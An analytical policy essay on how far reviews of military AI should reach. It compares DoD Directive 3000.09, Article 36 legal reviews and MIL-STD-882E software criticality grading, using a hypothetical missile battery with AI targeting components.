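A single mistake by an autonomous weapon is enough to cause an attack on the wrong target. Horowitz imagines a future air-to-air missile that uses computer vision to find its own target in an area where the enemy has cut communications. People exercise judgment when a commander authorizes the mission and an operator launches the missile. But nobody can overrule the missile after launch, so testing is the last chance to find errors in its vision algorithm.

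Decision-support software gives people one more chance. Suppose that software handles *N* targets and gets a share *e* of them wrong, and that an officer catches a share *c* of the mistakes. Then

wrong strikes = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

In a hypothetical case, an AI system selects 1,000 targets and gets 5% of them wrong. If an officer checks the targets and catches four out of five mistakes, the army makes 10 wrong strikes. Without the officer, it makes 50. An hour of a reviewer's time would therefore seem to be worth five times as much when spent on the autonomous version as on the version with an officer.

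The same formula shows how the argument can fail. If the officer catches only one mistake in ten, 45 of the 50 wrong strikes still happen. The number of targets matters too. If an army used an autonomous weapon with the same error rate against 20 targets, it would make one wrong strike on average, compared with 10 for the supervised software that handled 1,000. Decision-support software may be safer per target and still do more harm in total, because armies use it far more.

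A review of autonomous weapons would not catch the kind of error that led US forces to mistakenly hit a girls' school early in the Iran war. They had labelled the school as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon told the outlet that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If so, the strike fell outside the senior review of autonomous weapons. The article does not establish that an AI system chose the school, and outdated data can also mislead people who do not use AI.

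Supporters of the narrow view also value its clarity. The directive's categories depend on what the operator does, not on how sophisticated the technology is, so officials do not have to decide whether a program is advanced enough to count as AI, and the categories need not change each time the technology does. A programme manager can ask whether a person selects each target and usually get an answer. It is harder to judge how much a battlefield map "influences" a commander.

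That is not always true, though. The first exemption depends on how the Pentagon intends a weapon to function, and intentions are easier to change than hardware. Outsiders may also be unable to tell what a weapon did. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, with no data link to an operator. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

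A further argument is that weapons that skip senior review must still be tested. The directive's testing rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route a programme takes. Testers have to look for unexpected behaviour, check that any AI is robust and test the weapon again after later changes. Horowitz describes senior review as two extra rounds on top of the checks that every weapon gets. This argument is good for terminal guidance but weaker for the image detector, which gets these tests only if someone decides that it belongs to a weapon system.

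The last argument is that reviewers are scarce, since three of the busiest officials in the Pentagon cannot examine every program that marks objects in drone video. But Horowitz also writes that the reviews use a "simple checklist" of existing rules and place no undue burden on the armed services. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a rationed review must involve more than a checklist if its workload is the reason for rationing, and a review as light as Horowitz describes could cover a few important targeting programs with little extra work.

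### A review with no known cases

The public record does little to support the claim that senior reviewers have too much to do. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had needed senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) contrasts that plain answer with the Pentagon's later replies. Throughout 2023, the Pentagon said that it was always checking which reviews potential systems might need, but that it could not comment on any particular weapon, and it did not explain why.

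In August 2023 a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop that the department had started the process under the new rules, and suggested that the details were classified. This may mean that at least one weapon had entered senior review by then, or only that the working group had begun to meet. In June 2026 the Pentagon had still said little about how it had applied the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress should know more than the public, since the law requires the Pentagon to report to it every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

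So there was no queue for the first six years, and since then nobody outside the government can tell whether one has formed. If staff are scarce, the shortage is probably among the testers, engineers and lawyers who prepare each case and also work on every other weapon, rather than among the three officials who sign it. This is a guess about how the work is divided, because the Pentagon has not said how many staff hours a senior review takes.

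The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the standards for realistic testing and judges the results for major weapon programmes, faces a proposed budget cut of about two-thirds, which may reduce the number of testers. The cut would give supporters of a narrow review another reason to reserve attention for the most dangerous weapons. But it would weaken their case at least as much, because they rely on ordinary testing to catch faults in the systems that senior officials don't review.

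In 2023, Breaking Defense offered two possible explanations for the empty review queue. Either no programme had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or the Pentagon had waived the review for any that did. The article also suggests that the most advanced American projects, such as the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft, were still experimental and had not reached the stage that requires approval. If that is the reason, the threshold for review may be in a sensible place.

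Critics can reasonably answer that the review is too narrow because almost nothing triggers it. In the same years, an army corps was developing Maven's targeting tools, and none of that software would have required senior review as long as people approved the strikes. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Mary Wareham, who helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a policy of self-restraint". She objects mainly that the directive forbids nothing, so a wider review would not satisfy her either if the reviewers approved everything.

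Defenders of the narrow view can argue that a review may influence how systems are designed even if none are ever submitted, so a lack of submissions may mean that it is working. Developers who know that three very senior officials will ask about time limits, risks to bystanders and failure modes have a reason to design for those questions from the start. Those who want to avoid the review can leave the choice of target to a person.

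The 2012 directive probably discouraged some projects, partly through rumour and bad drafting. Horowitz reports that many people inside the Pentagon believed autonomous weapons were forbidden, and complains that such myths held back useful systems. Scharre adds that the text did not explain whom to ask for a review or how to begin one. The 2023 revision removed much of this confusion by adding a flowchart, a working group and an address for requests. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the result was meant as a green light for programme managers.

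There is less evidence that the directive improves designs. Anduril's Altius drone, whose operator still decides on each target, is consistent with that effect, but Anduril may have kept the operator's role for other reasons, such as technical limits or customers' wishes. The records that officials now have to keep on exempt weapons would provide better evidence. If many programmes in those records dropped an autonomous mode shortly before formal development, the directive is shaping designs.

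Even if it does, the incentive has a side effect, because a developer can avoid senior review by keeping the officer and automating everything before the officer's decision. Senior officials will then not examine the automated components, and the officer will have less to add as those components become more capable.

### The order to revise the directive

The presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and requires the Pentagon to review it every year. According to CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Until then, it followed the Pentagon's general rule that officials must renew, revise or cancel a directive every ten years.

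The memorandum leaves the direction of the change fairly open. Its call for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" could mean fewer reviews. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, which could mean more reviews. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed. It also provides for new vendor rules, the repeal of a 2024 memorandum on AI and, within 120 days, standard methods of testing AI for national security. It does not tell the Pentagon to redefine autonomous weapons or move the threshold for senior review.

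Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) asks whether 90 days is long enough to work out how a change might endanger American troops. He warns of friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also warns that an accident in an allied country could lead its government to close its bases or airspace to US forces, and that an enemy who understood this might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident.

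Two of Gallego's six questions go beyond the weapons that the directive defines. They ask how the Pentagon will prevent friendly fire that results from the recommendations of AI decision-support systems, and who is working to limit the civilian harm such systems may cause. Friendly fire does the same harm to a soldier whether the missile selected the target or an officer accepted a bad recommendation. Gallego asked for answers by June 26. Hegseth's office had not replied when Gallego spoke to NOTUS about a week after sending the letter.

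Horowitz, a former official, was calmer. He told NOTUS that the 2023 text was written to adapt to new technology, and that the armed forces would want reliable weapons whatever the update contained. He also saw a chance for Congress to put human judgment over the use of force into law, as a Senate bill would partly do. The Pentagon's statement to NOTUS shows why the wording matters. An official said the directive maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop, but the directive does not use that phrase. Horowitz has said the drafters left it out on purpose because they wanted to require human judgment over the use of force, not a person's approval of every shot.

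That difference affects the argument for exempting decision support. If a person must approve every strike, that person might catch the image detector's mistake. Under the directive as written, a commander may exercise judgment hours before a strike by sending an autonomous weapon into an area, and then nobody checks the individual target.

A July 2026 Just Security article argues that the directive's definitions need clarification, not an overhaul. One of its examples concerns the term "specific target group". A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear under the existing definition whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. If they may, the operator's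 choice of a group becomes close to permission to hunt for tanks, and the swarm looks autonomous. Adding a sentence or two about groups that break up could resolve this.

The article's other proposal is that the Pentagon say where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation would fit, which is harder to do in a sentence or two. The article also suggests that autonomy may in future lie less in any single weapon than in a network of connected platforms. If so, the problem is the unit that the directive reviews. A sharper definition of an autonomous weapon would not help much if each drone in the network only goes where other software sends it.

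The 90 days ran out on September 3, 2026. By early December no update to the 2023 directive had appeared in public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a new version without releasing it. If it has finished one, the law gives it 30 days to tell the defence committees in Congress what it changed and why.

The Pentagon is preparing to buy many more of the weapons that the directive covers. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would combine the military's scattered drone programmes. A November 30 memo set its start date as October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the 2023 exemptions are still in force by then, the command could put supervised autonomous guns on its uncrewed boats without senior review, as long as the guns fire at equipment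 and someone can describe the firing as defence.

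## The case for reviewing software that shapes an attack as part of the weapon

If a program chooses the targets and a drone carries the warhead wherever the program sends it, a reviewer who examines either one alone might see little to worry about. To avoid this, some critics of the narrow view would treat the software as part of the weapon, or as a weapon in its own right.

In discussing Pentagon policy, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS make this argument for software that can run an attack without people. Several international lawyers reach a similar view from the law on weapons reviews, but they would also review software that only advises a person.

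### Software as an autonomous weapon

Bondar and Mande start from Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon system by its ability to select and engage targets, regardless of whether it carries a warhead. People still usually picture a drone or a missile when they apply the definition. But orchestration software can now assign targets and determine when to strike, while the drones carry out its instructions. When the software does this without a person's approval, it fits the definition better than the drones do.

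Bondar and Mande expect that to happen soon, because the need for crews limits how many drones an army can use, and they see software as the only way around that limit. One strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the attack. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of about 400 types.

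The presidential memorandum of June 2026 adds a further argument for reviewing this software as part of the weapon. It requires AI systems themselves to be controllable, not only the munitions they direct. A definition limited to the munition would leave out the software that makes the lethal decision. The proposed definition of an autonomous weapon system therefore covers "any agent" that can choose and attack targets after activation without further human involvement, whether the agent is inside a munition or is a program that commands munitions.

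Read narrowly, this covers only software that selects and engages targets by itself. Delta and Maven would fall outside it as long as people approve the strikes. It would change current policy less than it sounds, because the directive already requires the operator to be a person. The main benefit is that officials could no longer treat the commanding program as an information system just because a different office bought it from a different company.

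The proposal does not define "agent", which could make it ineffective. Without its approving officer, the missile battery attacks by itself, but no single program in it both selects and engages targets. If each program counts as a separate agent, a contractor could keep them all outside the definition by selling them separately. Counting connected programs as one agent would bring the whole chain under the definition and fit the proposal's purpose much better, but a revised directive would have to state this explicitly.

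The sentence after the definition is much broader and would bring under the directive any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". The image detector fits that description even with the officer in place, since a box around a truck can lead the officer to approve a strike. The repair forecast arguably fits it too, since it helps get a launcher back into service. Read this way, the directive could require senior officials to approve a great many programs twice. Bondar and Mande probably don't intend this, because they present the sentence as a consequence of their definition, which still requires the agent to select and engage targets.

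Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026), a summary of the proposal, overstates what orchestration software does today when it describes it as "already selecting and engaging in the functional sense". Bondar and Mande write, more carefully, that the software will soon do so without an operator. As long as a person still approves each strike, it does not meet even their own definition.

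Bondar and Mande want the United States to adopt autonomy faster, and they warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They want the military to own an orchestration system that works with any maker's drones, build it into training and start experimenting now. They ask for evaluation after missions and for risk assessment as autonomy expands, but they propose no new review and don't identify which programs should go to senior officials. Calling the software a weapon could bring it more scrutiny, or it could mainly bring doctrine, trained users and money. The Pentagon group they would put in charge began in late 2025 with $225 million, and its budget request for 2027 was roughly $54 billion.

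### What Article 36 covers

The legal argument applies whether or not the software acts alone. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to check any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" against the Protocol and all other international law that binds that state. The duty applies as soon as the state begins to study the item, and again when the state develops, buys or adopts it.

The Protocol leaves its three key terms undefined. Buchan gives the meanings that lawyers commonly use:

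- A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, meaning acts of violence against the enemy in offence or defence. Some states, including France and Germany, also count cyberattacks that damage data or stop computers from working.
- A means of warfare is equipment that is not a weapon but has a "direct impact on the offensive capability of the force to which they belong". Justin McClelland, an officer who reviewed weapons for the British armed forces, proposed this definition in 2003.
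- A method of warfare is a general way of using weapons or means, such as high-altitude bombing or sending swarms of AI-enabled drones. One soldier's tactics in one fight don't count.

Klonowska (2022), a researcher at the Asser Institute, writes that the drafters left the terms open on purpose so that states could not escape the duty by inventing a new kind of tool. As a result, nobody knows exactly where the duty ends. In 2017, the Netherlands and Switzerland said that what counts as a means, apart from weapons, was "up for debate".

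Software can come under Article 36 as part of a weapon system. Buchan asks whether it is an "integral element" of the weapon, and applies this to Israel's Iron Dome, which identifies an incoming rocket, predicts whether it will hit a populated area, decides whether to intercept it and adjusts the interceptor's course in flight. Buchan treats all of this as one weapon system because the steps form an uninterrupted chain, which is close to the reasoning of the unbroken-path test. On Buchan's definition, Iron Dome needs review because an attack can be defensive, though Mimran (2026), in *JUSTICE*, notes that one might question whether a defensive tool needs review at all.

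Software can also be a means of warfare, even if a person decides whether to act on its output. Buchan gives three examples of Israeli systems used in the war in Gaza, relying on press and human rights reports. Lavender combines data to mark people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Gospel combines data to mark buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks marked people to their homes. Analysts check the suggestions from Lavender and Gospel, and people make the final decisions on attacks. Buchan counts all three systems as means of warfare because they help people find the enemy and so directly affect Israel's offensive capability.

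In the missile battery, the officer comes between the image detector and the missile, so under the Iron Dome reasoning the detector is a means of warfare but not part of the weapon system. Without the officer, it would be part of the weapon system under that reasoning. The detector must be reviewed in both cases.

### Klonowska's four criteria

Klonowska wants lawyers to describe Article 36 as requiring a review of "technologies of warfare" instead of a weapons review because, she argues, an army's choice of software may affect its ability to attack as much as its choice of weapons does. She describes such software as taking part in the "co-production of hostilities", meaning that people and software together produce a result that neither would have reached alone.

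To decide which software needs review, she proposes four criteria:

1. **Legal risk.** Could the item, or the intended use of it, break international law?
2. **An integral role.** Will it form an integral part of critical decisions such as targeting, within a chain of effects that ends in harm?
3. **Actionable information.** Does it interpret, translate or filter information before a person sees it, in a way that may significantly affect the decision? A camera that only displays video does not, but software that recognizes targets does.
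4. **Use in hostilities.** Do the armed forces intend to use it to support critical decisions in the fighting?

Klonowska is slightly unclear about how the criteria combine. Her discussion of legal risk suggests that this risk alone could justify a review, and that the other criteria are for items that seem lawful. But her summary joins the criteria with "and", which implies that an item must meet all of them. This stricter reading makes more sense as a limit on what gets reviewed, because almost anything an army owns could help somebody break the law.

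The second criterion is the hardest for outsiders to apply. Klonowska imagines facial recognition software that misidentifies certain women more often than other people. An army could run it alongside operations to improve its accuracy, without relying on the results. If targeting staff began to depend on it, it could lead to unlawful attacks. Automation bias makes such dependence more likely, as does de-skilling (the loss of abilities that people no longer practise). A tool can therefore become integral even if its manual still describes it as advisory.

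### What cyber weapons suggest

Lawyers have already had to decide how Article 36 applies to malicious code, which has no metal parts and may do its damage far from where anyone launched it. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), use this experience to propose limits for AI:

- Tools that can inflict harm and destruction need review.
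- Tools that a state intends to use only below the level of armed conflict do not.
- Civilian software needs review when a state acquires it for use in a conflict.

The harm criterion is hard to apply to an image detector, because drawing a box around an object doesn't itself hurt anyone. Klonowska draws a broader conclusion from the same practice. If states review code that causes damage indirectly, through a chain of effects, she argues, they should also review software whose recommendations lead to damage. She excludes passive cyber espionage, which only collects information.

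The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges without needing anyone at the plant to agree, whereas the image detector's mistake harms people only if the officer accepts it. The comparison with cyber weapons is therefore a good argument for reviewing software that can cause harm without a person's approval, but a weaker one for reviewing software that only gives advice.

In the Lieber Institute's *The IDF Introduces Artificial Intelligence to the Battlefield* (2023), Tal Mimran and Lior Weinstein discuss a case somewhat closer to the detector, in which a cyberattack disables air defences so that aircraft can bomb. They count the cyberattack as a means of warfare that supports the bombs, although pilots and commanders still decide whether to attack. But disabling air defences is itself a hostile act, unlike a detector drawing a box around a truck.

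Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja try to avoid this dispute in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). They recommend a functional approach, which they credit to the legal scholar Damian Copeland. Reviewers ask whether international law regulates what the software does, and spend less time arguing over whether it is a "means". An image detector helps soldiers tell military targets from civilian ones, which the law requires them to do. The weapon-assignment tool affects the size of the blast, and the law limits how much civilian harm an attacker may accept.

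This approach can also cover software that has nothing to do with attacks. International law governs how ships move, so the navigation software of an uncrewed surveillance vessel would presumably need review, though Buchan would leave navigation out. The broader coverage is acceptable if the aim is to keep armed forces within the law generally, but it doesn't help limit the number of reviews.

### What governments say they review

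Jevglevskaja stresses in *International Law and Weapons Review* that the reach of Article 36 depends on how governments interpret it. Fourteen states compared their review procedures at a 2015 forum (UK government, 2016). But states usually keep the reviews themselves secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many have covered decision-support software.

A 2017 paper by the Netherlands and Switzerland, quoted by Buchan, addresses a case close to the battery's. It would include a targeting sensor in the review of a missile system if the state acquires and installs the sensor as part of that system. On the same basis, the review might include an image detector delivered with the launchers but not an identical detector on a server at headquarters. Denmark's military manual requires review of "all weapons, weapons systems and delivery systems", which leaves it unclear whether separate software is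 covered. A Belgian officer whose views the ICRC reports gives a similar scope, and includes existing weapons if an added accessory changes how they function. A detector that feeds targets to an old launcher might count as an accessory.

Australia's rules use the broader phrase. The Australian Department of Defence requires staff to involve its lawyers in any study, development or purchase of new means of warfare, and to obtain a legal review before the item enters service. Australia also accepts that a cyber capability may be a weapon, means or method "in certain circumstances", according to a statement recorded in the Cyber Policy Portal. CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare* reports that Canada took a similar position in 2022, accepting that the duty applies to some cyber capabilities but not all. These statements would allow either country to review an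 image detector without clearly committing it to do so.

The United States has not joined the Protocol, and it denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind countries outside the treaty. It reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Buchan points out that this policy covers weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare more generally, so the system boundary matters more for the United States than for most countries. A 1979 US Army regulation limited a weapon system to components with a "direct injuring or damaging effect". Read literally, that definition includes the warhead but excludes even terminal guidance. Directive 3000.09 is broader, but officials can still argue that targeting software lies outside the weapon system.

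If the Dutch and US armies both bought the missile battery, the Dutch would have to review the image detector as a means of warfare, on Buchan's reading of the law, but the Americans might not review it at all.

Israel has not joined the Protocol either, and scholars disagree about whether it conducts legal reviews of its weapons. Buchan lists Israel and the United States as the only countries outside the Protocol known to carry out such reviews. He quotes a 2016 statement in which Israel called reviews of new weapons the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare. Mimran, a former adviser to Israel's justice ministry, writes that the United States has adopted reviews "unlike Israel", but the article he cites for this dates from 2002 and can't show what Israel has done since. Israel's statement makes it more likely that some reviews take place, but it doesn't establish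 that anyone reviewed Lavender or Gospel. Mimran argues that Gospel and Fire Factory, a strike-planning tool, should undergo legal review because they guide operational decisions.

Lawyers have looked for other duties that would bind both countries. Buchan argues that states must check new weapons and means before their forces use them, because the Geneva Conventions oblige states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict. This duty is narrower than Article 36, because it begins later and concerns only the law of armed conflict. Mimran and Weinstein point to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty that Israel has joined. Its monitoring committee has advised that protecting the right to life calls for preventive measures, including legal reviews of new weapons. The United States denies that reviews are a general legal duty, so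 neither argument is likely to change its practice soon.

### The missile battery under each version

The table applies these views to the battery with the officer in place. For CSIS, "yes" means the component would count as an autonomous weapon under the directive, while for Klonowska and Buchan it means a state bound by Article 36 should review the component's legality.

| Component | CSIS, narrow reading | CSIS, wide reading | Klonowska | Buchan |
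|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector, tracker, target-ranking model and weapon-assignment tool | No, unless approval is removed | Yes, if each counts as an agent | Yes | Yes, as means of warfare |
| Terminal guidance | No, while it follows the approved target | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of the weapon |
| Maintenance predictor | No | Arguable | No | Probably not |

The tracker filters information in the way that Klonowska describes, even though it only reports where vehicles are. It merges several sensor reports into one position and discards the rest. The raw drone video would not meet her third criterion.

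On the narrow reading, the CSIS proposal adds nothing to the review of this battery until somebody removes the officer. The legal version covers the image detector from the start, so it could catch the fault that makes the detector mistake a school bus for a military transport. The legal version is better for finding such faults before anyone relies on the software.

### Does everything contribute to an attack?

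The main objection to a broad boundary is that nearly all military software contributes to attacks in some way. Even a payroll program does, because it helps keep soldiers at their posts. If any contribution were enough to require intensive review, reviewers would never finish, and they would have less time for the software that picks targets.

The wide reading of the CSIS proposal provides no good way to resolve this, because "can lead to a kill" sets no limit on how remote the link may be. McClelland's definition of a means of warfare does set a limit, but it depends heavily on the word "direct". Suppose that better repair forecasts keep nine of the battery's ten trucks running instead of eight. The battery can then fire an eighth more missiles, which is surely an impact on its offensive capability. Lawyers would call that impact indirect, yet they accept that a mine-clearing vehicle is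 a means of warfare, even though it too only helps other forces to attack.

Under Buchan's more precise rule, surveillance systems need review if they collect and process information "used in the targeting process". This covers the image detector but not payroll. It also explains why he excludes software that maps terrain, as long as the map isn't used for targeting. But Mimran describes software from the Israeli company Rafael that links sensors to weapons and selects the best shooter by location, line of sight, effectiveness and ammunition. Calculating line of sight requires terrain data, and an error in that data could change which weapon fires, so the map becomes part of the targeting process.

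Excluding software by type is therefore unreliable, and reviewers would do better to check where the output goes. Klonowska's criteria do this fairly well. A terrain map on a driver's dashboard fails the second and fourth, but the same map inside a targeting program could meet all four. The criteria also work for a language model that both summarizes intelligence about possible targets and drafts leave rosters. Only the summaries shape an attack, so the legal review can concentrate on them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that debates and rules should concern particular AI systems and their applications, not AI as a whole.

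The objection is much weaker against the tests Klonowska and Buchan propose than against one that covers "any agent whose actions can lead to a kill". It still has some force, because a large headquarters may use dozens of programs that filter information for targeting, and Klonowska's word "significantly" leaves room for argument about each one. Someone also has to trace the programs' outputs before anyone can decide which programs to exempt.

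Article 36 does not prescribe how to carry out a review, which makes the workload more bearable. Buchan writes that a single official may do it, and that a review can be less intensive while a tool is only under study. Vestner and Borgesano suggest that for cyber tools, a review by the military lawyers who advise on an operation may suffice, and they offer Germany's practice of reviewing cyber tools during operational planning as a model for AI. Buchan is more doubtful about leaving AI to lawyers in the field, since they may lack the technical knowledge and have no engineers to ask. An army could comply on paper by having a lawyer quickly sign off on every targeting program, but that would probably miss the problems a review is meant to catch.

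### What a legal review can decide

A duty to review software does not imply that using it is unlawful. According to Buchan, the reviewer first asks whether Article 36 applies, then whether a specific rule bans or restricts the item, and then whether a general rule does. The answers concern the item's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse.

Many items are lawful in some conditions and unlawful in others. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle that carries a machine gun and chooses its own targets. In tests, it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately when it moves slowly over stable ground in good weather, but does much worse at speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions it needs. Australian reviewers can likewise find a weapon "generally lawful" and add instructions for its use.

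A reviewer of the image detector who learned about the school bus might require someone to look at the original video before any strike on a large vehicle near a school. This condition could do more good than banning the detector, because it may still be better than tired analysts at finding trucks in open country.

Goussac and Liivoja write that if a legal review finds software unlawful, that finding should override any advice in favour of using it, but officials remain free to reject lawful software on technical, ethical or other grounds. An Article 36 review covers only legality, so realistic testing would have to find other faults. A ranking model that wasted missiles on decoys might pass the review, as might an image detector that sometimes mistook friendly vehicles for enemy ones, since accidental friendly fire does not generally break the law of armed conflict.

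In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) describe the use of AI targeting tools in Gaza as part of a broader failure to follow the law, but they argue that two of these tools, Lavender and Gospel, could in principle pass an Article 36 review. They attribute the problem less to the tools' design than to how people used them, at a speed and scale that made it harder to comply with the law. If they are right, requiring legal review of every targeting tool would not have prevented most of the harm.

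A reviewer could address part of this problem by assessing the software under its expected use. If an army plans to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with 20 people, that pace is part of the software's normal use. The reviewer would learn little about performance at that pace from tests that gave analysts ten minutes for each image. They could ask for tests at the planned pace or cap the number of targets at a lower level.

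The United States also has lawyers check particular operations. CCDCOE quotes the US position that legal review has at least two stages, one for the new weapon and one for each operation that uses weapons. The image detector still needs review before the operational stage, because a lawyer who checks a planned strike sees a target labelled as a truck, a location and an estimate of civilian harm. The lawyer cannot know how often a vehicle labelled as a truck is actually a bus unless somebody has already examined the detector and passed on its error rate.

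## The case for grading each component by its influence on the outcome

The tests discussed so far determine whether a component gets intensive review, but not how thorough that review should be. A lawyer who checks a planned strike needs someone to have already examined the image detector, for example, but that examination could take an afternoon or a year. The third view sets a level of scrutiny for each component, which is higher when its errors could do more harm and when there is less to prevent an error from causing that harm. American military engineers already grade software in roughly this way to prevent accidents.

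### How the safety standard grades software

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out how to find and reduce hazards in military equipment. For hardware, engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability. A program written for one weapon has no failure record to estimate a probability from, so engineers assess software by combining severity with a category for how much control the software has. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) describes this use of control categories as unique to the standard.

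| Control category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no planned way to detect a fault and step in |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act at once to prevent an accident |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or produces safety-critical information for critical decisions, with several independent safeguards in either case |
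| 4. Influential | Produces safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies or carries information that matters for safety |

The category names don't match the terms in Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected, whereas category 2 software can cause an accident unless something stops it.

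Severity has four levels, based on injury, financial loss and environmental damage. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could leave someone with a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. It is marginal if it could make someone miss at least a day of work or cost at least $100,000. Anything less severe is negligible.

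Each combination of category and severity has a number from 1 to 5, the software criticality index.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum work:

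1. Engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests.
2. They do the same but need not analyse the code.
3. They analyse only the requirements and architecture, and still run in-depth safety tests.
4. They run safety tests without any of those analyses.
5. They do nothing further, once safety engineers have confirmed that the software has no bearing on safety.

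A project can leave some of this work undone if it records the resulting risk. The risk counts as high for software with an index of 1, serious for 2, medium for 3 and low for 4. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk. These rules apply only if the contract requires the standard.

The 2012 text defines an accident as unintentional death, injury or damage, which seems to cover a missile that hits a school bus by mistake. An amendment in September 2023 removed most of the doubt by adding civilian harm to the standard's aims and definitions (Hales 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). The Pentagon plan behind the amendment gave examples of munition features that would protect civilians, such as a way to abort a munition after launch or to adjust its explosive yield, but these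 would not stop a detector from mislabelling the bus.

Hales lists no change to the software categories. The working group also planned to draft a successor, MIL-STD-882F, but GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) still shows the amended 882E as the most current version.

### Grading the missile battery

A wrong strike can kill, so severity is catastrophic for every component that could contribute to one. The control category is harder to assign, and safety engineers might reasonably disagree with some of these grades.

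| Component | An officer approves each strike | Nobody approves |
|---|---|---|
| Image detector, tracker and target-ranking model | Category 3 or 4, index 2 or 3 | Category 1, index 1 |
| Weapon-assignment tool | Category 3, index 2 | Category 1, index 1 |
| Terminal guidance | Category 1, index 1 | Category 1, index 1 |
| Maintenance predictor | Category 4 or 5, index 3 to 5 | The same, unless another component uses its forecasts |

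Terminal guidance gets the most rigorous treatment because it steers the missile in its last seconds, when nobody can intervene. The weapon-assignment tool fits category 3 because it proposes a launch that the officer must complete.

The image detector belongs in category 3 if the information it produces is "safety-critical" and in category 4 if it is "safety-related." The standard defines safety-critical information as information whose failure could have catastrophic or critical consequences, and safety-related information as information whose failure could have only marginal or negligible ones. A label that could send a missile into a school bus is safety-critical, so the detector belongs in category 3. But the matrix includes a box for category 4 software with catastrophic consequences, which should be empty under these definitions. A contractor who wanted the lighter grade could cite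 that box to argue for category 4.

Category 3 also assumes several independent safeguards. The battery has only one, an officer who may be looking at pictures from the same drone that misled the detector. An engineer who applied the definition strictly would ask for another safeguard, such as a second sensor, before accepting the grade.

Even with the lighter grade, the detector would get in-depth safety tests and an analysis of its requirements and architecture. Under the direct-control test, it would get only ordinary software testing. The safety standard requires less scrutiny for software that informs an operator than for software that steers a missile, but software that informs an operator is exempt only if its information has no bearing on safety.

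If the army replaced the officer's approval with a button to cancel within thirty seconds, the weapon-assignment tool would move to category 2. The index for catastrophic accidents is 1 in both categories 1 and 2, so the tool would need as much work as if no officer were involved. Under the standard, requiring a person to approve a lethal action reduces the work somewhat, but giving them only a veto does not.

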